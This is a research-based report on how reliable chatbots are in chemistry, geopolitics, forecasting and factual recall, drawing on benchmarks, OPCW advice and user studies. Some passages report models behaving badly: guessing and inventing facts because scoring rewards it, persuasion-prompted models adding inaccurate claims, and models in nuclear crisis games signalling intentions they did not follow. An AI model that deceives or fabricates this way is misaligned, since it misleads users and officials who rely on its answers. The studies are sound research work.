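Professional software can convert a compound's name into a structure almost perfectly, and a free program called RDKit can read SMILES strings and count their atoms. A chatbot with such a tool doesn't have to work out the structure of ethyl acetate from memory, but it still has to choose the right tool, enter the right compound and interpret the result. If it enters methyl propanoate by mistake, the software will correctly analyze that compound instead of ethyl acetate.

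Two systems from 2023, both built on GPT-4, showed what a chatbot could do when connected to tools. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, could search the web, read the manuals of laboratory equipment, write code and control instruments. In one simple test, it turned plain-language requests into instructions for a robot that placed coloured liquids in patterns on a plate. It also planned and ran some well-known reactions, although people still moved the plates by hand.

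ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature, looking up compounds and checking safety. The system planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and an automated laboratory carried it out. Chemists rated ChemCrow's answers as more accurate than those of GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4, when used as a grader, could not reliably distinguish ChemCrow's answers from plainly wrong ones. Later tests in which one model grades another may have the same problem.

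By 2026, companies were selling access to automated laboratories. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of an advisory group to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, describes two kinds. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. A RAND study cited in the report identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. For example, if the goal is a certain shade of paint, a robot mixes a sample, a sensor measures its colour, and the software uses the difference from the target shade to choose the next mixture. According to the advisory group, AI agents can now coordinate several stages of such work with little human guidance.

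A chatbot connected to tools may act on its own wrong answer, whereas a chatbot without tools depends on a person to act on it. But the laboratory can also measure the result and expose the error. Connecting a chatbot to tools also allows a safeguard to be placed between them. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks both the compound and what the user wants to do with it. The filter allows questions about the dangers of a controlled compound but blocks an instruction to make it.

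### Why chemical misuse is a different problem

A toxic chemical does not reproduce, so the harm it does depends on how much of it someone makes and releases. A chemical attack can kill many people, but it cannot start a pandemic, as a pathogen that passes from person to person can.

Larger quantities also make preparations easier to notice. Making ten times as much of a substance takes roughly ten times as much of its precursors, the chemicals used to make it. Governments restrict and track many of these precursors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW advisory group, people who wanted to make chemical weapons have also needed specialised equipment and a great deal of tacit knowledge, for example to fix a failed reaction or produce larger amounts.

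For these reasons, an equally detailed answer is usually less worrying in chemistry than in biology. But the controls cover only chemicals that governments already know about, and software can propose new ones. In a 2022 experiment that the advisory group discusses, researchers changed the settings of a drug-discovery program, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The program was a specialised design tool, not a chatbot, and a predicted molecule is still a long way from a substance someone can make and use.

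Automated laboratories could weaken the controls in another way. If a customer designs a molecule with software and a remote laboratory makes it, the customer may never buy the precursors or touch the equipment. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity. The advisory group says this is possible "in principle" and reports no case of it. If it did happen, the laboratory's own checks on its customers and their orders would matter more. Shao and colleagues audited 22 models with requests about controlled compounds and found that the chatbots' own checks are uneven.

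### What the chemical weapons organisation has said

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Convention. Its scientific advisers have followed the subject for more than a decade, and in 2025 a group of 15 experts studied it for a year. In their March 2026 report, the experts concluded that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry relevant to the Convention, and that it may reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The report is advice and does not commit the OPCW to any action.

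The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the experts mostly recommend that it watch developments and work with others. They want it to keep a list of companies that offer software for planning chemical syntheses, paying special attention to software that anyone can use without an identity check, and to tell these companies about the risks. They also suggest that it develop a list of warning signs to help governments recognise misuse, including accidental misuse caused by ignorance or too much trust in automated output.

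Many of the other recommendations are about how the OPCW itself could use AI. Software could extract data from governments' declarations under the Convention and flag inconsistencies, with a person checking the results. Inspectors could ask a secure chatbot, cut off from the internet, for technical information about equipment and chemical processes. The experts also propose that the OPCW use synthesis-planning software to look for gaps in the present controls before someone exploits them.

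## How well do chatbots answer questions about geopolitics?

Chatbots usually describe a country's institutions accurately but often leave out the details that specialists consider most important. They also make many mistakes about the news. The best forecasting systems built on the same models now predict events about as well as top human forecasters. Many geopolitical questions have no agreed answer, and a chatbot's reply can depend on which company made the chatbot and which language the user writes in.

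### Facts, forecasts and judgements

Anyone can look up when Finland joined NATO (April 2023). Saying whether another country will join by the end of 2028 requires a forecast, which nobody can check until then. Whether NATO's expansion has made Europe safer is a matter of judgement, and future events are unlikely to settle it.

A single question, such as whether sanctions against a country are working, can involve a fact (how far its exports have fallen), a forecast (its budget deficit next year) and a judgement (whether the result justifies the cost). A chatbot may answer all three in the same confident prose, so the reader has to work out which parts they could check.

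"Expert-level" also means something different in each case. For facts, it means making as few mistakes as a country specialist who has time to check, and including the details the specialist would. For forecasts, it means matching the accuracy of the best forecasters over many questions. Reputation is a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. When he later checked thousands of expert predictions against events, the average expert barely did better than chance.

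For judgements, it can mean only that a particular group of specialists thought the answer treated the main positions fairly and left out nothing important.

### Facts in the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of chatbots on news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the main results are based on 2,709 answers.

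The journalists found some problem in 81% of the answers and a significant problem in 45%. The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing as well as those with factual errors. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, such as a chatbot attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%.

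Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing fault, compared with less than 25% for each of the other chatbots. If each chatbot gave a quarter of the answers, the average for the other three was about 17%. An answer with a bad source may still be true, but the reader can't use the source to check it.

This study followed up a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025, and it reports progress in some areas since then. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. All four chatbots have changed a great deal since the study. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers. The study did not give human writers the same questions, so it shows how often chatbots fall short of journalistic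 standards but not whether a busy reporter would do better.

### Facts about how countries work

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight free chatbots on subjects that change more slowly than the news. The 30 topics, from 15 countries, included elections in Egypt, the caste system in India, the conflict in West Papua and the National Health Service in Britain. The chatbots wrote paragraphs on these topics in 2025, in English and local languages. Specialists gave each paragraph one to five points for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. For orientation, they used a one-paragraph description of each topic that another specialist had written or checked.

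The country averages for factual accuracy ranged from about 3.75 to 4.38. Scores for balance were generally lower and fell to 3.38 in Peru. Grok had the highest overall average (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35) and ChatGPT (4.10). Meta AI had the lowest (3.63). Gemini did well here despite doing badly in the broadcasters' study, partly because Dragomir and colleagues did not score sourcing.

According to the raters' notes, the chatbots correctly described Romania's health system as short of money and staff, but largely omitted the hospital fires and corruption cases that have made Romanians distrust it. On French secularism, they explained the principle and mentioned disputes over headscarves, but often left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that the disputes were about. Several said that Egypt's elections are tightly controlled but did not make clear how this is done, for example by disqualifying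 candidates or jailing challengers.

These answers were mostly accurate but not deep, because they were neither specific nor complete. This is partly because the test asked for short paragraphs. A user who asked "which laws?" might have got all three, but the study did not test follow-up questions.

Answers about Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt had overall averages above 4.10, compared with 3.88 or less for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. Dragomir and colleagues think chatbots do better where good material is plentiful and easy to find. This fits the case of Egypt, where human rights groups have documented the persecution of gay people for decades and several chatbots described it in detail. For West Papua, where more of the evidence is in local and specialist reporting, the answers often mentioned only "long-standing tensions". Stricter raters in some countries could also produce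 a difference of half a point.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers score many forecasts together because a single forecast such as "70% likely" is neither right nor wrong. The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster says there is an 80% chance that two governments will sign a border agreement by June. If they sign, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, it is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

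The score also penalises overconfidence. If the forecaster gives 80% on ten questions and eight of the events happen, the average score is 0.16. A colleague who gives 95% on the same questions scores better on the eight events that happened but much worse on the two that did not, for a worse average of about 0.18. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that models from 2023 were often overconfident and did about as well as random guessing.

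### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, runs tournaments between bots and Pro Forecasters, whom it selects. A bot is a program that gets a forecast from one or more language models. Metaculus has published the instructions for its own simple bots. The model receives the question, some background and a summary of recent news. It notes how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, and describes one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. After a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, it gives a probability. Stronger bots do more research and combine several forecasts.

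The tournaments use a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is calculated by dividing the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 80%.

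| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

In summer 2026, the team of ten Pros outscored the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Any difference between them is probably much smaller than it was in 2025, though the result doesn't prove that they are equal.

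When Wilson ranked individual people and bots together, human pros took the first four places. They held six of the first ten, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depended on which bots were in it, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the first two places in the Cup that ended in September, the first time an AI had won. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives examples of how such systems succeed. For a question about Ethiopia, a system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, says an AI can do a week of a skilled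 forecaster's research in half an hour. He also warns that results like the Cup's are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

Most of the winners are specialised systems, so someone who asks ChatGPT about next month's election will not get forecasts of this quality. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind and will match the top humans by the end of 2026. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's simple bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news service, would have come 33rd among the 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It would also have come 33rd among the 54 who took part most actively, which is in the lower half of that group.

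### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and a version of Grok tested a year later scored 0.102. At that point the superforecasters were ahead by 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

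In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

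Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and had hardly updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also wrote that the Metaculus Pros had always beaten the bots "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results no longer support this.

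Its more serious objection is that the systems may be copying. On many ForecastBench questions, a system can see the current prediction market price, which already reflects what many people think. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that at least 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown. None clearly beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system may therefore need to do little more than use the market price well to match the superforecasters on these questions. The objection does not apply to the questions ForecastBench generates from data series, where several systems also did well, or to the Metaculus tournaments, where the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

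### How much of this is about geopolitics?

None of these results includes a separate score for geopolitics, and the organisers' reports do not give the share of questions that are geopolitical. The 17 categories in Metaculus's spring tournament include geopolitics, politics, elections and nuclear risks, but also sport, space and cryptocurrencies. Its two examples of typical questions are how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. One of ForecastBench's five data sources is ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests around the world. The other four are Wikipedia and sources of economic and financial data.

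A system could therefore match the Pros overall while doing worse on wars and diplomacy. Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench has few questions like those its own clients ask, about new geopolitical situations with little data. Even questions about conflict can be fairly routine. Past figures help a lot in predicting whether a country will see more battles next month than its recent average, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular government will accept a ceasefire.

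Officials also need conditional forecasts of what would happen if they acted differently, such as the chance of a ceasefire if a country's allies stopped supplying weapons. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

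Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. War may be more likely if a country calls up its reserves, but perhaps only because governments call up reserves when they already expect war. To find out whether the call-up itself raises the danger, a researcher would have to replay history without it. Since that is impossible, the institute is trying *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. The game is much simpler than the world, but they can use it to test whether an AI confuses a warning sign with a cause.

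### Judgements change with the language and the developer

A chatbot may answer the same question differently in different languages. In 2024, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch tested models with BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. The models often contradicted themselves from one language to another. For example, China, the Philippines and Vietnam all claim the Spratly Islands, and a model may name a different owner when the user asks in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese. A likely reason is that texts in each language tend to favour the claims of its speakers. Each user then gets their own side's answer, with no sign that the territory is disputed.

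A chatbot's answers also depend on who developed it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe well-known political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of prominent people in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model's assessments differed between English and Chinese.

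Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold the state's "core socialist values", so some differences are deliberate. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. The exact ratio warrants some caution because the US government, a rival of China, chose the claims to test. Dragomir and colleagues rated DeepSeek slightly above Meta AI, but their 15 countries did not include China, and a chatbot that is fair on most subjects can still be unreliable on the few that its government cares about.

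Other chatbots also leave gaps in their answers. When Dragomir and colleagues asked about political extremism in France, several models focused on the far right and paid less attention to the far left, Islamist networks or excesses by the state. Every sentence in such an answer can be true and neutral in tone, so a reader would need to know the subject to notice what is missing.

### Foreign-policy advice and simulated crises

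The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, has tried to measure which policies models tend to recommend. In its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action when the country deciding was China or Russia than when it was the United States or Britain.

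The benchmark has no answer key, so its scores do not show which model gives the best advice. Escalation is sometimes the right choice, so a model that always recommends restraint could also be dangerous. But the results show that an official's choice of chatbot could affect the advice they get. The seven models are now old, and newer ones may give quite different advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, played over many turns. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes signalled intentions that they did not follow. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Larger nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. At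 most, models reduced the level of violence.

These results are worrying, but they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would recommend nuclear war to a real government. The models played leaders in a game where they could use nuclear weapons without killing anyone. They were not advising a person who could object, ask for alternatives or consult someone else. The models played only each other, so the games do not show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

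Simulations are more useful for comparing models under controlled conditions. Researchers can run the same crisis repeatedly and change one thing, such as the deadline. Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive under a deadline. An official could not have learned this from a single conversation. To find out how such tendencies affect real decisions, researchers would have to compare officials who use a chatbot with those who do not.

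### Why detailed answers persuade

A reader who accepts a one-sided account of a war may never discover the bias, whereas a baker who follows bad advice ends up with a bad loaf. The reader may judge the account mainly by how well informed it sounds, so a detailed answer has an advantage even when the details are wrong.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) measured this advantage. Its three experiments tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people in conversations about 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions after different kinds of conversation and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

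Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. The most successful prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model made less difference.

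The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When GPT-4o was given the prompt about facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to produce many facts for one side may run out of good ones and add weak or invented ones. Participants could not easily tell the difference during a short conversation, so the extra claims still helped to persuade them.

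The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the figures do not show how accurate a chatbot is when a user asks for a neutral explanation. They are more relevant when someone other than the user has written the instructions, as in the political campaigns and covert influence operations that reportedly use AI to talk with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive than the experts.

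## Can a reader tell when a detailed answer is wrong?

A reader usually can't tell from the answer alone. In experiments, longer answers made people more confident in a chatbot without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Specialists have trouble too. Reviewers have found many wrong answers in the key to an exam that experts wrote to test chatbots. Readers do better when they check an answer against something outside the conversation.

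### Why models make up details

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. When they asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a plausible title and a year, all of them wrong.

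The paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, traces such errors to pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so the model cannot work out a birthday that its training text never mentions, but it has still learned that a date usually follows a question about someone's birthday.

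Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which a model labels statements as valid or invalid, and half of the statements are random errors. They prove that the share of errors in the model's own writing will be at least about twice the share of statements it mislabels. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones. Their argument also gives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training, because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the share never seen at all.

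The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could still avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would be useless.

Many expert questions concern obscure facts, such as the date of a little-known treaty or the temperature at which a particular enzyme stops working. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models made up more about concepts that appeared less often in their training text.

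### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points. Guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). An examiner who wants guessing to pay only above some threshold *t* can set *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds.)

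| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A leaves the other 40 blank, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right. With no penalty, Model B wins by 64 points to 60. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Model B loses 108 points for its 36 wrong answers and finishes on −44, while Model A still has 60.

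Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine, including the graduate-level science test GPQA, gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, and stating the penalty in the instructions so that a model can take it into account.

Human feedback can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Web search helps when it finds the answer, but otherwise a model still does better under the usual scoring if it guesses.

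The scoring argument explains why guessing persists, but not how much of the problem comes from scoring. Also, no single confidence threshold for answering suits everyone. Someone looking for ideas may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while someone measuring out a medicine would want far better odds than 90%.

### Calibration

A guess does less damage if the reader knows it is a guess. Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows two imaginary chatbots that each give 300 answers, with a stated confidence for every answer.

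| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right, if well calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |

The overconfident chatbot is off by 15, 20 and 25 percentage points, so its average calibration error is 20 points. Some researchers square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here that makes the error 20.4 points.

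A chatbot's stated confidence helps a reader spot wrong answers only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and in ChemBench several models failed at this. Good calibration doesn't guarantee it. A chatbot that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell which answers to doubt.

Models did very badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 2.7% of them correctly, with a calibration error of 89%, which means it was nearly certain of its answers even though almost all of them were wrong. GPT-5 answered 25.3% correctly, with a calibration error of 50%.

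These figures exaggerate the overconfidence an ordinary user would see. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so they selected for cases where a model's confidence was misplaced. They also marked some right answers as wrong because the answer key contains errors.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. A right answer adds to a model's score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, found in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

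The best models now do much better. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer about 9%. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard and got 67% right, so it got about 24% wrong. The comparison is rough because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy.

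Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. For Fable 5.2 this is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. At that rate, a model that got 60% of the questions right would give wrong answers to only 1.6% and would decline or partly answer the other 38.4%.

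A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But the Gemini figures suggest that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without waiting for others to change their benchmarks.

The more useful figure for a reader is the share of complete-looking answers that are wrong, which is about 12 in 91, or roughly one in eight, for Fable 5.2 on these questions. The share should be lower for everyday questions, which are easier. Still, most readers won't become suspicious at an error rate of one in eight, even though it is too high to ignore when the answer matters.

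### What readers do with detail

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested whether people can tell when a model is right. In the study, 301 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

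The researchers also measured the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer and which users don't normally see. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right answer had the higher confidence, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened in about 75% to 78% of pairs using the models' internal confidence, but in only 59% or 60% using the participants' confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

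In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest type, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted the long explanations most and the shortest type least. But the long explanations did not make them better at spotting wrong answers. The rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest type, a difference too small to be meaningful.

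An explanation can reveal little about whether an answer is right. One question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When instructed to, it wrote explanations for this same answer that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". One of the confident explanations said that collisions conserve velocity, which is false (they conserve momentum). A reader who checked only the final answer would have missed this error.

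People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

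The models are old and got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. A current chatbot would be right more often. Participants also had little expertise, could not ask follow-up questions, and in the trivia experiments were told not to look anything up. The study therefore shows what people can tell from reading an answer, and they could find out more by checking it. Its finding about length fits the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which filling an argument with facts made it more convincing and less accurate.

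### When the conversation goes wrong

Medicine provides the best evidence of what happens when people have to ask the questions themselves. For an audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers put health questions to five chatbots in February 2025, and reviewers judged about half of the answers problematic. The researchers had worded questions to invite bad advice, so the share is a poor guide to ordinary use. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

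A trial from the University of Oxford, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is more informative because it tested what the models knew separately from how well people did when using them. About 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group.

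Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. Users often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. In many cases the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but the user's final answer did not include it. The participants were acting out a situation, so they may have taken less care than real patients. The models also date from 2024, and newer chatbots may ask more questions. But the trial shows how far a test score can overstate a chatbot's usefulness.

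A chemistry answer can be reasonable in one setting and dangerous in another, as a poisoning case shows. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

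Bromide and chloride behave similarly in many chemical reactions, so one can replace the other for some purposes, such as cleaning. But bromide builds up in the body and affects the nervous system. The man developed paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of his blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay in hospital.

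Only the man has seen what ChatGPT wrote. His doctors inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, but they don't know whether he mentioned food, or whether the chatbot warned him and he ignored it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

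The case therefore can't show how often chatbots give such advice, or even that this one gave bad advice. It does show that a reader can check a statement, find it true and still come to harm by using it for the wrong purpose. The man had studied nutrition at college, which made him confident enough to experiment, but he didn't know enough to see the danger.

### Trained biologists on an unfamiliar subject

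More training may not help much outside a person's own field. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, recruited 12 people with graduate training in biology and gave them an hour to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological development. Esvelt could mark their predictions against an expert answer that neither they nor the models had seen, a long technical report on the subject that was about to be published. Ten people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone.

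The group with the chatbot averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the other two people averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article, marked the same way, scored 36. Those who used Claude often accepted a mistaken claim it made early on and based the rest of their answer on that claim.

The difference between the groups is not statistically significant. If one of the two people without the chatbot had scored 30 points lower, the averages would have been equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the marking, so the scores depend on the judgement of the model that had misled the participants. The study is not good evidence that the chatbot made people do worse. But the low scores do suggest that a biology degree did not protect them from a plausible mistake on a subject they didn't know.

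Esvelt, who helped write the technical report, then questioned the same model while trying not to reveal the answer. The model's summary of the conversation scored 80. Esvelt had asked it to reconsider its claims whether they were right or wrong, while the participants had mostly not challenged them. But someone who knows the answer also knows which tangents to avoid, and may give hints without meaning to. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeated its mistake however often Esvelt questioned it, and scored 5.

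### Why checking is hard even for specialists

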